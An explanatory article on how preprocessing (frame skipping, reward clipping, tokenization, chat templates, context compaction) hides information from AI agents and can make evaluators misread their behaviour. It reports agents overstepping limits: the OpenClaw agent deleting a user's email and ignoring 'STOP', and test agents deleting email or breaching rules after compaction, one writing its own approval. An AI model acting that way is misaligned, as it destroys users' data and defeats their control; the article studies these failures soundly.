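Whether frame skipping hides the lasers can change from one episode to the next. In the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium code, each Atari episode starts with a random number of idle frames, from 1 to 30 by default. Half of these numbers are odd, so if the blinking follows the console's frame count, an agent with a skip of 4 and no merging would see the lasers in about half of its episodes. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the agent is careful only some of the time.

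Skipping a random number of frames keeps an object that blinks every second frame from staying hidden permanently. Some older versions of the Atari environments repeat each action for 2, 3 or 4 frames at random, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*. Each skip of 3 switches the agent between odd and even frames, so the object soon comes into view.

### What merging two frames still misses

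Merging two frames solves the problem in Space Invaders, but not for every blink pattern, because the software still discards the first two frames in each group of four. A game may draw an object on only one frame in four, perhaps because four characters take turns on the screen. If that frame is the first or second in each group, the agent never sees the object. A flash that lasts a single frame has only a 50% chance of reaching the agent.

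Merging can also erase objects. It keeps the brighter value of each pixel, so it preserves a light laser on a black background but removes a dark object that blinks on a light background. If the object is drawn every second frame, each merged pair contains one frame without it, and the bright background from that frame replaces it. The agent never sees the object, whether it is drawn on odd or even frames, whereas a plain skip of 3 would show it half the time.

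### Skipping twice

Researchers usually apply these steps with a wrapper, a layer of software that changes what passes between the environment and the agent. But some environments already skip frames. The Farama Foundation lists two current versions of each Atari game. The "v5" version repeats each action for 4 frames by default, while the "NoFrameskip-v4" version does not repeat actions. If a researcher adds a wrapper that also skips 4 frames to the v5 version, the agent acts only once every 16 frames, or about four times a second. Its stack of four images then covers more than a second of play instead of about a quarter of a second.

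Gymnasium's wrapper stops with an error if the environment already skips frames. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* documentation warns users to apply its wrapper only to environments without a built-in skip, but a researcher who doesn't read the warning could easily skip frames twice.

Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) report in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* that double skipping gave their agents an effective skip of 16, because the environment and the wrapper each had a skip of 4. The agents still reached a median of 148.4% of the human score across 49 games, so a good score doesn't show that the skip is set as intended. The setting also affects comparisons between studies, since 10 million decisions cover 160 million frames at a skip of 16 but only 40 million at a skip of 4.

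Double skipping can also stop the merging step from working. The wrapper in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* merges the last two frames it receives. If the environment has already skipped frames, these two are four frames apart in the original game, so their frame numbers are both odd or both even. By the rule above, the Space Invaders lasers would again be either always visible or never visible. This assumes that the environment does not merge frames itself, and the environment's documentation lists no option for doing so.

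An environment's name is not enough to determine its settings. EnvPool, a library for running many environments at once, also gives its Atari tasks names ending in "v5", but their default settings follow those of NoFrameskip-v4.

### How much do the settings matter?

Castro trained Mnih and colleagues' DQN algorithm on five Atari games, with five random seeds per game, and found that frame-skip and frame stacking can both have a large effect on its scores. He takes this as evidence that the games are only partially observable. If one screen showed the full state, adding earlier screens would give the agent no new information. The stacking results support this argument more directly than the skipping results, because changing the skip also changes how often the agent can act.

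Castro also found a large effect from whether an episode ends when the agent loses a life. By default, it does in Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL but not in Gymnasium or Dopamine. This can change what the agent learns about danger, because the agent loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards if the episode ends, but may lose only a few seconds of play if the game continues. An agent trained on episodes that continue might take more risks, and an experimenter who did not know about the setting could mistake this for a general disregard for survival.

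A few games do not start until the player presses a button. In Breakout, the player must press "fire" at the start and again after losing each life. If the player doesn't, the screen stays frozen and the episode never ends, as the Farama Foundation explains. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL press the button automatically at the start of an episode. Otherwise, an agent that has not learned to press "fire" would appear to have stopped trying.

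Libraries can produce different results even when they implement the same algorithm. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared versions of PPO, a common training algorithm, on 56 Atari games. In Atlantis, the average score was about 881,000 with Stable-Baselines3, 946,000 with CleanRL and 2.09 million with OpenAI's Baselines. Results differed partly because the libraries allowed different numbers of frames per episode. After the researchers corrected this, the better implementations still differed significantly in nine games. The learning curves suggested that other inconsistencies remained undiscovered.

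### Clipping the reward

Preprocessing can also remove information from the reward. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards, turning every gain into +1 and every loss into −1. Castro describes this as a form of aliasing, because a gain of 1,000 points becomes identical to a gain of 1. The agent therefore learns to collect rewards as often as possible rather than to maximise its total points.

Ms. Pac-Man shows how this can change an agent's behaviour. The player moves through a maze eating pellets and can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase it. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) lists a pellet at 25 points and a ghost at between 100 and 1,600. A ghost can be worth as much as 64 pellets, but after clipping, a ghost and a pellet are each worth +1.

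Van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents without clipping by using a method they called Pop-Art. Clipping keeps the learning updates to a manageable size, so they needed another way to do this. Their method rescales the values that the network learns to predict:

Ỹ = (Y − μ) / σ

Y is the original target, an estimate of future reward, and μ and σ are its running mean and standard deviation. Whenever μ or σ changes, the method adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. Unlike clipping, this keeps large rewards larger than small ones.

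The agent trained with clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the agent trained with Pop-Art hunted ghosts and scored higher. Both agents received the same kind of images, so the first agent behaved as it did because preprocessing had changed the goal that training rewarded, not because it failed to see the ghosts.

This is good evidence that clipping can alter a learned goal, but Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the behaviour without counting how many ghosts each agent ate. They also removed the clipping and added the rescaling at the same time, which could have affected how well the agent learned. Better learning alone would not easily explain the difference, though, because even an agent that learned perfectly from clipped rewards would have no direct reason to prefer a ghost to a pellet.

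The first agent learned to treat ghosts like pellets because the reward it received in training encouraged this. An experimenter who looked only at the game's score, which rewards eating ghosts, might mistake this fault in the training reward for goal misgeneralization.

Removing the clipping does not always improve the score. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot a mothership to reach the next level, which earned many points. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but this safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because both agents considered only rewards in the next dozen or so seconds. The Pop-Art agents did at least as well as the clipped agents in 32 of 57 games.

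*Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that reward clipping tends to work well because many Atari games are designed so that collecting lots of rewards, whatever their size, is a good strategy. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that an alternative method, which compresses large values without making them equal, performed significantly better than Pop-Art and became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari. Clipping is still common, and Delfosse and colleagues used it in their 2026 experiments.

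Frame-skip and clipping can also interact. The software adds up the rewards from the skipped frames. If it then clips the total, an agent that destroys two enemies within four frames gets the same +1 as an agent that destroys one. If the agent gains 100 points and loses 5 in those frames, the total of 95 also becomes +1, and the agent receives no sign of the loss.

Clipping can cause more trouble outside Atari. Stable-Baselines3's wrapper turns every reward into −1, 0 or +1. In a maze with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.01 for each step, a 20-step path to the goal would normally earn about 9.8. If the wrapper clipped each step's total reward, the same path would earn −18, from 19 steps at −1 and a final step at +1. An agent that could end the episode early might then learn to do so instead of seeking the goal.

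### Video at one frame a second

Some AI models that accept video receive only about one frame per second, while the Atari pipeline gives the agent 15 observations a second. At one frame per second, an event that starts at a random moment and lasts *d* seconds, where *d* is less than 1, appears in a sampled frame with probability *d*. A warning light that flashes once for 0.2 seconds would be missing from the model's input 80% of the time.

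Skipping frames may hide a flash even if it repeats. Suppose a light is on for half a second, then off for half a second, over and over. If the model gets one frame per second, every frame shows the light at the same point in its cycle, so the light appears to be either always on or always off. A person watching the full video would see it blinking.

An evaluator could mistake an error caused by skipped frames for dishonesty. For example, a model might watch a video of a robot and report that the robot never touched a forbidden object, when it had touched one briefly between two sampled frames. The report would be false but consistent with every frame the model received. Giving the model more frames from that second could reveal the contact, but asking it to think longer about the same frames would not.

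## What do tokenization and prompt formatting hide from a language model?

Before text reaches a language model, a template wraps it in extra markers and a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Tokenization keeps every letter and digit but makes some of them hard for the model to use. Templates can distort the input more, because they can add to the developer's instructions or leave some of them out.

### How byte-pair encoding builds tokens

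Most current language models use some form of byte-pair encoding. The method starts from single characters, or from the bytes that store them, and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. Suppose the training text contains "line" five times, "lines" three times, "fine" twice and "pin" once.

| Step | Most common pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 11 | in |
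| 2 | in + e | 10 | ine |
| 3 | l + ine | 8 | line |

After three steps, "line" is a single token and "lines" is line + s. A word that never occurred in the text, such as "fines", becomes f + ine + s. Real tokenizers repeat the process many thousands of times.

The model receives each token as a number. If "line" is token 9, nothing about the number 9 indicates that the word has four letters or that the third is an n. The model has to learn this in training, for instance from text that spells words out.

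Joining the tokens again restores the exact text, so two different texts never produce the same tokens. The data-processing inequality therefore becomes an equality, meaning that the tokens carry as much information as the text. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) describes byte-level tokenization, which Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 use, as lossless. Early tokenizers stored only whole words and replaced any unfamiliar word with an "unknown" token, so the original word was lost.

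Tokenization obscures letters and digits but doesn't remove them, and models can recover much of this information. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes models that answer questions with competitive accuracy even when the text is split into individual characters. But models can still benefit from explicit spelling information. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding it to each token improved results on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection with spelling.

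### Letters

Simple spelling questions are now mostly easy, even for fairly small models. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the tasks were counting the characters in a string, checking whether it contains a given letter, recognising palindromes and picking the longest of several strings. With four worked examples in the prompt, 25 of the 32 scores on these tasks for models with at least 27 billion parameters were 90% or higher.

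Two other tasks remained difficult. When models had to count the single-letter edits that turn one string into another, the best scored 89% and the others at most 43%. When they had to extract the characters between two numbered positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, none got more than 6.75% right. The test did not include the largest commercial models, which may do better.

Tokenization accounts for some of the remaining errors. When models counted the characters in English words without examples or a reasoning step, accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Longer words tend to have more tokens, so length alone could explain part of this drop. Comparing English words with random strings of the same length controls for this, because tokenizers cut the random strings into smaller pieces (1.9 characters per token on average, against 3.2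 for English). Of 197 such comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those.

Giving a model time to reason does not always help. With four examples, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without its reasoning mode and 88.6% with it.

A spelling task can also be harder for one model than for another because their tokenizers differ. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude's tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's split it into five.

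In a hypothetical test of obedience, a user tells an agent to keep a public notice under 280 characters, and the agent posts one with 291. An evaluator might record that the agent ignored the limit, when it may have tried to comply and miscounted. The evaluator could check by setting the limit in words instead of characters or by letting the agent count with a program.

### Digits

Tokenizers also split numbers differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for groups of up to three digits.

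GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The token 456 stands for 4,560 in the first number and 45,600 in the second, so the model has to work out its value from how many digits follow.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which is when every token holds three digits. Most of its errors looked as if it had shifted one number by a few places before adding.

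Digit grouping is only part of the cause. Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which appear to use single-digit tokens, made more of these digit-alignment errors overall. Claude Opus 4.1 groups digits the same way as GPT-5, but most of its errors came from carrying a 1 wrongly. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The problem largely disappears when a model can run code. With code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed only when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

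Digit grouping could confound a test for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. For example, evaluators might give a model 30-digit sums in an ordinary prompt and 31-digit sums in a prompt that warns of restrictions if it scores too well. A lower score on the second set could come from the extra digit. Using the same sums in both prompts would rule out this explanation.

### Similar names and identical words

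Near-identical names seem likely to cause similar trouble. Suppose a folder contains the files "report_v1", which ends in the digit one, and "report_vl", which ends in a lower-case L. Their tokens differ, so a model that opens the wrong file had the information needed to tell them apart. In some fonts, however, the names look the same to a person, so an evaluator might wrongly accuse the agent of inventing a second file. There seems to be no good measurement of how often current models confuse such names.

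Ayoobi and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which one word has several possible sets of tokens. A tokenizer normally turns "unbelievable" into a single token, but a model can also write it as un + bel + ievable. The researchers put brackets around 5% of the important words in news articles and told open models of up to 30 billion parameters to replace them. In more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes returned the same word in different tokens. Ayoobi and colleagues call these results phantom edits, because the tokens change but the text doesn't, so a reader would think the model had disobeyed.

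The researchers argue that the model treats the new tokens as a real replacement. This is possible, but a model that ignored the instruction and copied the word could produce the same result. A word often has one token when it follows a space and another when it doesn't, so removing the brackets may be enough to change its tokens. When the researchers also blocked the alternative tokens, models often made a proper replacement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because blocking every way to write the old word would push any model towards a new one.

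### Puzzles that test perception as well as reasoning

The layout of an input can obscure shapes, just as tokens obscure letters. If software writes a 64×64 grid as rows of numbers, a square's right-hand neighbour comes next in the text, but the square below it comes 64 numbers later. The text still contains the whole grid, but the squares of a vertical wall are no longer next to each other.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Researchers often treat low scores as evidence of weak reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether models fail earlier, when they read the images.

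The study used three similar tests: Mini-ARC, which has smaller grids; Bongard-LOGO, where the solver sorts line drawings by a hidden concept; and ACRE, where the solver works out which objects activate a board. In the first stage, a model saw one image at a time and described it in words, so its descriptions could not reveal the rule connecting the images. In the second stage, a model solved the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions.

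With the extra stage, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker open model, improved from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, the rate reached 82.5%, not far below the 93% GPT-4o achieved alone.

In the first set of comparisons, the same model wrote the descriptions from the same images, so they could not add information about the images that was missing from its input. The improvement suggests that the relevant signal was present in the input but obscured.

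Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC tasks, 50 ACRE tasks, and 100 Bongard-LOGO tasks. They classified each failure by its first mistake.

| Test and method | Failures | Misread an example | Inferred the wrong rule | Misread the test image | Misapplied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, one stage | 44 | 38 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mini-ARC, two stages | 37 | 22 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
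| Bongard-LOGO, one stage | 38 | 25 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Bongard-LOGO, two stages | 27 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| ACRE, one stage | 38 | 29 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| ACRE, two stages | 32 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o descriptions | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In the one-stage runs, 103 of the 120 failures began with a misread image. The second stage reduced these to 62, but reasoning failures doubled from 17 to 34. Each failure was classified by its first mistake, so some of the 103 tasks would still have failed through later reasoning errors even if the image had been read correctly. Both models are also far behind current ones, which may read such images much better.

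### Nine presentations of the same game

ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, consists of games without instructions. The agent receives a grid of up to 64×64 numbers, each representing a colour, and has to discover what it controls and how to win. Unnecessary actions carry a heavy penalty. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) prepared nine presentations of the opening frames of two games and scored how well each conveyed seven things, including the object the player controls, the goal and a winning plan.

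| Presentation | Main content | Text tokens | Score (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy Encoder | Whole grid and object lists, as text only | 3,500 | 3 |
| Exploded Inventory | Enlarged picture of each kind of object | 180 | 3 |
| Surprise Map | Picture that highlights unusual areas | 270 | 4 |
| Look-alike Threads | Links between matching shapes | 140 | 6 |
| Blueprint | Simplified map | 100 | 8 |
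| Foresight Strip | Predicted results of possible actions | 140 | 12 |
| Visual Routines | Computed paths, fits and connections | 240 | 15 |
| Role Ledger | Guesses about each object's role, with tests | 380 | 20 |
| Fused Briefing | Map, computed relations and guesses | 370 | 25 |

Brevity doesn't explain the high scores. The longest presentation tied for the lowest score, but five of the short ones scored only 3 to 12. Among the three best, Visual Routines added software-computed relations, such as the number of steps between two objects. The Role Ledger instead contained guesses about which object was the player and which was the goal, and the Fused Briefing included both. The player and the goal were among the things scored, so the scores partly measure how many answers a presentation supplied.

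Banwait scored the presentations knowing which was which, and two frames are a small sample. The guesses were also less reliable in 14 other games with keyboard controls, where the guesses about the player's object were right in only six.

Evidence from actual play is mixed. In a single trial on the first level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it received the grid as numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 when given a picture. In full runs with another model, the agent cleared 143 of 183 levels without the briefing and 138 with it. It used fewer actions per cleared level with the briefing, but the second run was shorter and differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the briefing's effect. Banwait claims in a subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. The single trial supports this for one level.

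The same fault could affect a test of obedience. In a hypothetical grid world, the user forbids an agent to enter red squares, and the harness sends the map as rows of numbers. If the agent moves down into a red square, an evaluator might conclude that it doesn't care about the rule when it had failed to work out which number represented the square below. In that case, the agent should break the rule less often when the same map comes as a picture or with a sentence naming the colour of each neighbouring square.

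### What a chat template adds or leaves out

A chat template joins the system, user and assistant messages into the single prompt the model receives. It typically puts a start token at the beginning and role markers around each message, then opens the assistant's turn so the model writes a reply. The system message usually contains the developer's standing instructions.

Templates can change a prompt's content as well as its format. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025) lists the templates of several open models. The Qwen 2.5 template includes a default system message stating that the model is Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. The Llama 3.2 template depends on the current date, so a test repeated the next day has a slightly different input. Gemma 2 doesn't support system messages.

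If a harness has a system message for a model like Gemma 2, it can stop with an error, drop the message or merge it into the user's message. Dropping the message removes the instruction. Merging keeps the words but removes the marker that identifies them as the developer's. The table gives hypothetical examples of how each change could mislead an evaluator.

| Change to the system message | Behaviour | Possible wrong conclusion |
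|---|---|---|
| Template inserts a default | Model names its maker when asked who it is | Training alone gave it this self-description |
| Template inserts the date | Model answers differently on two days | Its values are unstable |
| Harness drops the message | Agent deletes files without asking | It disobeyed the developer |
| Harness merges the message | Model follows a later, conflicting user request | It ranks users above developers |

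In the third example, the developer's message told the agent to ask before deleting anything. The developer's own log still contains that message, so the transcript looks like clear disobedience. The instruction's visibility rate is zero, however often the evaluator repeats the test. If the evaluator compared this model with one whose template delivers the message, the second would appear more obedient even if the two were equally willing to follow instructions. (An instruction can also arrive safely and disappear later, when the harness shortens the history.)

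### How much can a template change the results?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured the effect on base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no separate training in conversation. They gave two Qwen2.5-Math models the same mathematics problems in different templates. The R1 template, which DeepSeek had used to train a reasoning model, describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering. The figures are average scores on five benchmarks.

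| Template | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's mathematics template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| No template | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The researchers then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, and with suitable practice problems it reached about 40% whichever template they used. Training therefore seems to add about 32 percentage points with the R1 template but only 7 with no template. Much of the larger gain came from recovering an ability the template had suppressed. Liu and colleagues advise more caution in claiming huge gains from reinforcement learning alone.

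This pattern may be specific to Qwen. Liu and colleagues suspect that its training text included questions joined directly to answers, which would explain why it works best without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek base models they tested were more likely to answer a question when given a suitable template. Even Qwen did not always do better without one. On one set of competition problems, the larger model scored 0.2% without a template and 16.7% with Qwen's own.

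A claim about a model's character could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose researchers measure how often a model admits uncertainty before and after reinforcement learning, using a prompt template that stops it from answering sensibly before training. They might conclude that training made the model honest, although it might have admitted uncertainty just as often before training in a format it could use.

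*As a Language Model* (2026) reports that switching the chat template on or off also changes the voice in which a model refers to itself. It cites earlier work in which the template changed how much models trusted documents retrieved for them. If a model repeats a false statement from a retrieved document, the cause may therefore be partly the template rather than a general tendency to trust such documents.

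The template used in training can influence whether a model later refuses harmful requests. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" models to imitate larger "teacher" models on harmless instructions. They trained one version of each student with the chat template and another with plain text, then gave every version the same safety tests using the chat template. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests from one test, SORRY-Bench.

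| Student model | Before training | Trained with plain text | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the student's template, but their follow-up test doesn't fit this well. Gemma's rate was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did, so the large increase required the combination. On another safety test, Llama complied with 29.8% of requests when neither used the template, which was worse than when only one did (11.4% and 13.4%).

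Training in one format may also carry over only weakly to tests in another. That would explain why the students trained with plain text improved less at following ordinary instructions too. Budathoki and colleagues argue against this explanation, partly because their plain-text Llama model was less capable than one they had trained by another method, yet complied with more harmful requests on one test.

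The prompt format can change what researchers conclude about the training data. A team that trained Gemma on harmless instructions in plain text might report that they barely affect refusals, while a team that used the chat template might report that the same instructions made the model far more likely to comply with harmful requests.

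## What is lost when an agent's history is summarised or cut?

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, although she had asked it only to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explained that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaced the earlier history with a summary. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote.

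A screenshot shows Yue sending the agent messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while it continued to run deletion commands. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

The lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after the new messages. The harness may have held those messages back until the agent finished its current series of commands, but the screenshot doesn't show whether this happened. The screenshot also doesn't include the summary, so the claim that the instruction was lost rests on Yue's account. Later experiments show that the failure Yue described does happen.

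### How compaction works

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, describe the process with a simple rule. Let H be the history, ℓ(H) its length in tokens, L the longest input the model accepts, and α the fraction of L at which the harness acts. When ℓ(H) ≥ αL, the harness replaces H with C(H), where C is the compactor, usually a language model with a prompt that asks for a summary. In a typical system:

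1. The harness counts the tokens in the history after each turn.
2. When the count reaches the threshold, it asks a model to summarise the work so far, including the goal, the progress and the next steps.
3. It starts a new context that contains the system message, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also keep the latest turns or the files in use.
4. The agent resumes work, and the cycle repeats when the new context fills up.

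Most harnesses summarise the agent's history when the context window is 90–95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The agent itself often writes the summary, but some harnesses use a smaller, cheaper model.

From the first compaction onwards, the compactor is part of the preprocessing pipeline. If its summary leaves out a rule that appears nowhere else in the new context, the rule is a removed signal. The agent then sees the same context it would have seen if the user had never stated the rule and the compactor had written the same summary. The two histories are aliased, meaning that the agent can't tell them apart from what it sees.

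The loss can be severe because summaries are short. In tests by Wang and colleagues, histories of 100,000 tokens were on average 182 times as long as their summaries. Longer histories had only slightly longer summaries. For one set of agent histories, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens when the history had 10,000 tokens and 631 when it had 100,000. The summary of the longer history had to cover ten times as much material, including any instructions, in almost the same space.

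### Recreating the inbox incident

Wang and colleagues built a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked a gpt-oss-120b agent to suggest deletions. The request included the rule "don't act until I tell you to", but the agent had a working deletion tool. The harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going." but never approved a deletion.

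The researchers produced 20 histories, compacted each one into a summary, and continued each summary five times with different wording, which gave 100 sessions. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, the agent deleted email in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule.

The summaries kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 without the rule (37%). Losing the rule made deletion much more likely, but most agents that lost it still deleted nothing, perhaps because the original task was only to make suggestions.

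These figures are less precise than 100 sessions would suggest, because the sessions share 20 summaries. Only about 5 of those summaries kept the rule, and the zero before compaction comes from just 20 histories. The agent was also at an earlier stage of the task before compaction, when it may have had less reason to delete anything.

A second condition avoids the timing problem. The researchers continued from the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The rule's presence was the only planned difference, so this is better evidence that its absence caused many of the deletions.

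The other 13 sessions need a different explanation, since the rule was in the agent view. In one, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. These look more like failures to follow the rule, but compaction may still have contributed. At least one summary dropped the rule and described the task as deleting promotional email and spam. For an agent with such a summary, the restated rule would have conflicted with its apparent task.

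### Does the missing rule cause the violation?

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules. In one scenario, a company forbids email to outside addresses. After the agent does a long series of harmless tasks, a user asks it to send a document to an external lawyer. Software checks the address in the agent's tool call, so the main result doesn't depend on a person or another model judging the agent's behaviour.

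With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen never gave the agents a rule, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time. The forbidden actions were mostly ordinary, helpful ones, such as emailing a lawyer, so an agent that takes one after losing the rule is doing what many agents would do if they had never been given it.

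Chen suggests that compaction can be worse than never stating the rule, because DeepSeek's rate was 59% after compaction and 37% without a rule. But each figure comes from 27 episodes, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

Chen then checked whether each summary still contained the rule. In five of the models, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. These episodes include both ordinary compaction and conditions in which Chen added text designed to push the rule out. In a separate check of 81 compaction episodes, three models voted on whether the summary had kept the rule. Agents broke it in none of the 18 episodes where it was judged to have been kept and in 40% of the other 63.

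A poor summary might omit the rule and also confuse the agent in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the omission caused the violations. Chen therefore edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. With a summary that omitted the rule, GLM-5.1 broke it 60% of the time. With the same summary and the rule put back, it never did. It also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone did not cause the failure, at least at that modest length. (Restoring a missing signal can also serve as a general test of whether an agent ignored something or never received it.)

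### The model that writes the summary

Chen also had three models write summaries for one another. Each cell below gives the share of 15 episodes in which the agent broke a rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seemed exceptionally obedient when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rules in more than half of the episodes when DeepSeek or Claude wrote the summaries. An evaluator who compared the three models, each in its own harness, could have mistaken the effect of GLM's better summaries for a stronger tendency to follow rules.

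Chen's conclusion that the violations depend on the summariser is well supported, but the claim that they don't depend on the agent goes too far. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules in 93% of episodes and Claude in 33%, so the agent also made a difference. Claude may have been more cautious about the requests themselves, even without the rule.

### Which rules disappear without consequence?

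Losing a rule from the history matters less when the model has already learned to behave that way. Chen compared five company policies, such as a spending limit of $100, with four widely shared safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for the company policies and by 6 for the safety norms.

If an agent still protects private data but ignores the spending limit, an evaluator could conclude that it obeys only the rules it agrees with. But the agent may no longer have either rule in its context, and may be protecting private data because it was trained to.

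The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule appears. In a test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message, because the harness kept that message intact. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came from a user and by 45 when it came from stored memory. A researcher comparing developer instructions with user instructions could therefore wrongly conclude that a model respects users less.

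### How often do summaries drop instructions?

To measure this on a larger scale, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 instructions into long histories of chats, tool use and online research. The instructions included using metric units, not opening a confidential folder and restating each question before answering it. On average, the summaries and other shortened histories kept only 17% of the instructions.

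That average depends heavily on the test. It includes two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary, and these kept almost nothing. The chat histories were also artificial. Each combined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first as no longer applicable.

But artificial histories can't explain the whole result, because the open models also kept few of the instructions in the research histories, which came from single tasks. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 instructions that had occurred naturally in requests to coding agents.

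Losing an instruction doesn't always change what an agent does. For the natural instructions, the researchers had a model choose between a compliant and a non-compliant action. It chose the compliant one 80–86% of the time after compaction, and 93–98% of the time when they added the instruction back. Many of the lost instructions evidently asked for something the model would have done anyway.

An instruction's position had a large effect on whether the summary kept it. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with one summary prompt kept 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Users often state their rules at the start, where they are most likely to be lost. Repeating an instruction or calling it important helped, but neither guaranteed that it would be kept.

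### Why ordinary scores miss the loss

Compaction removes so much that it might make agents do worse on long tasks. Salle and colleagues tested this by varying the history length at which compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run on average. At the highest, the models whose histories grew long enough to test the question compacted them only about once or twice.

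Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with the threshold on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning research, and on ProgramBench, where they rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was more sensitive to it, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench with the lowest threshold and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 or more. Results on a third benchmark varied too much to support a conclusion.

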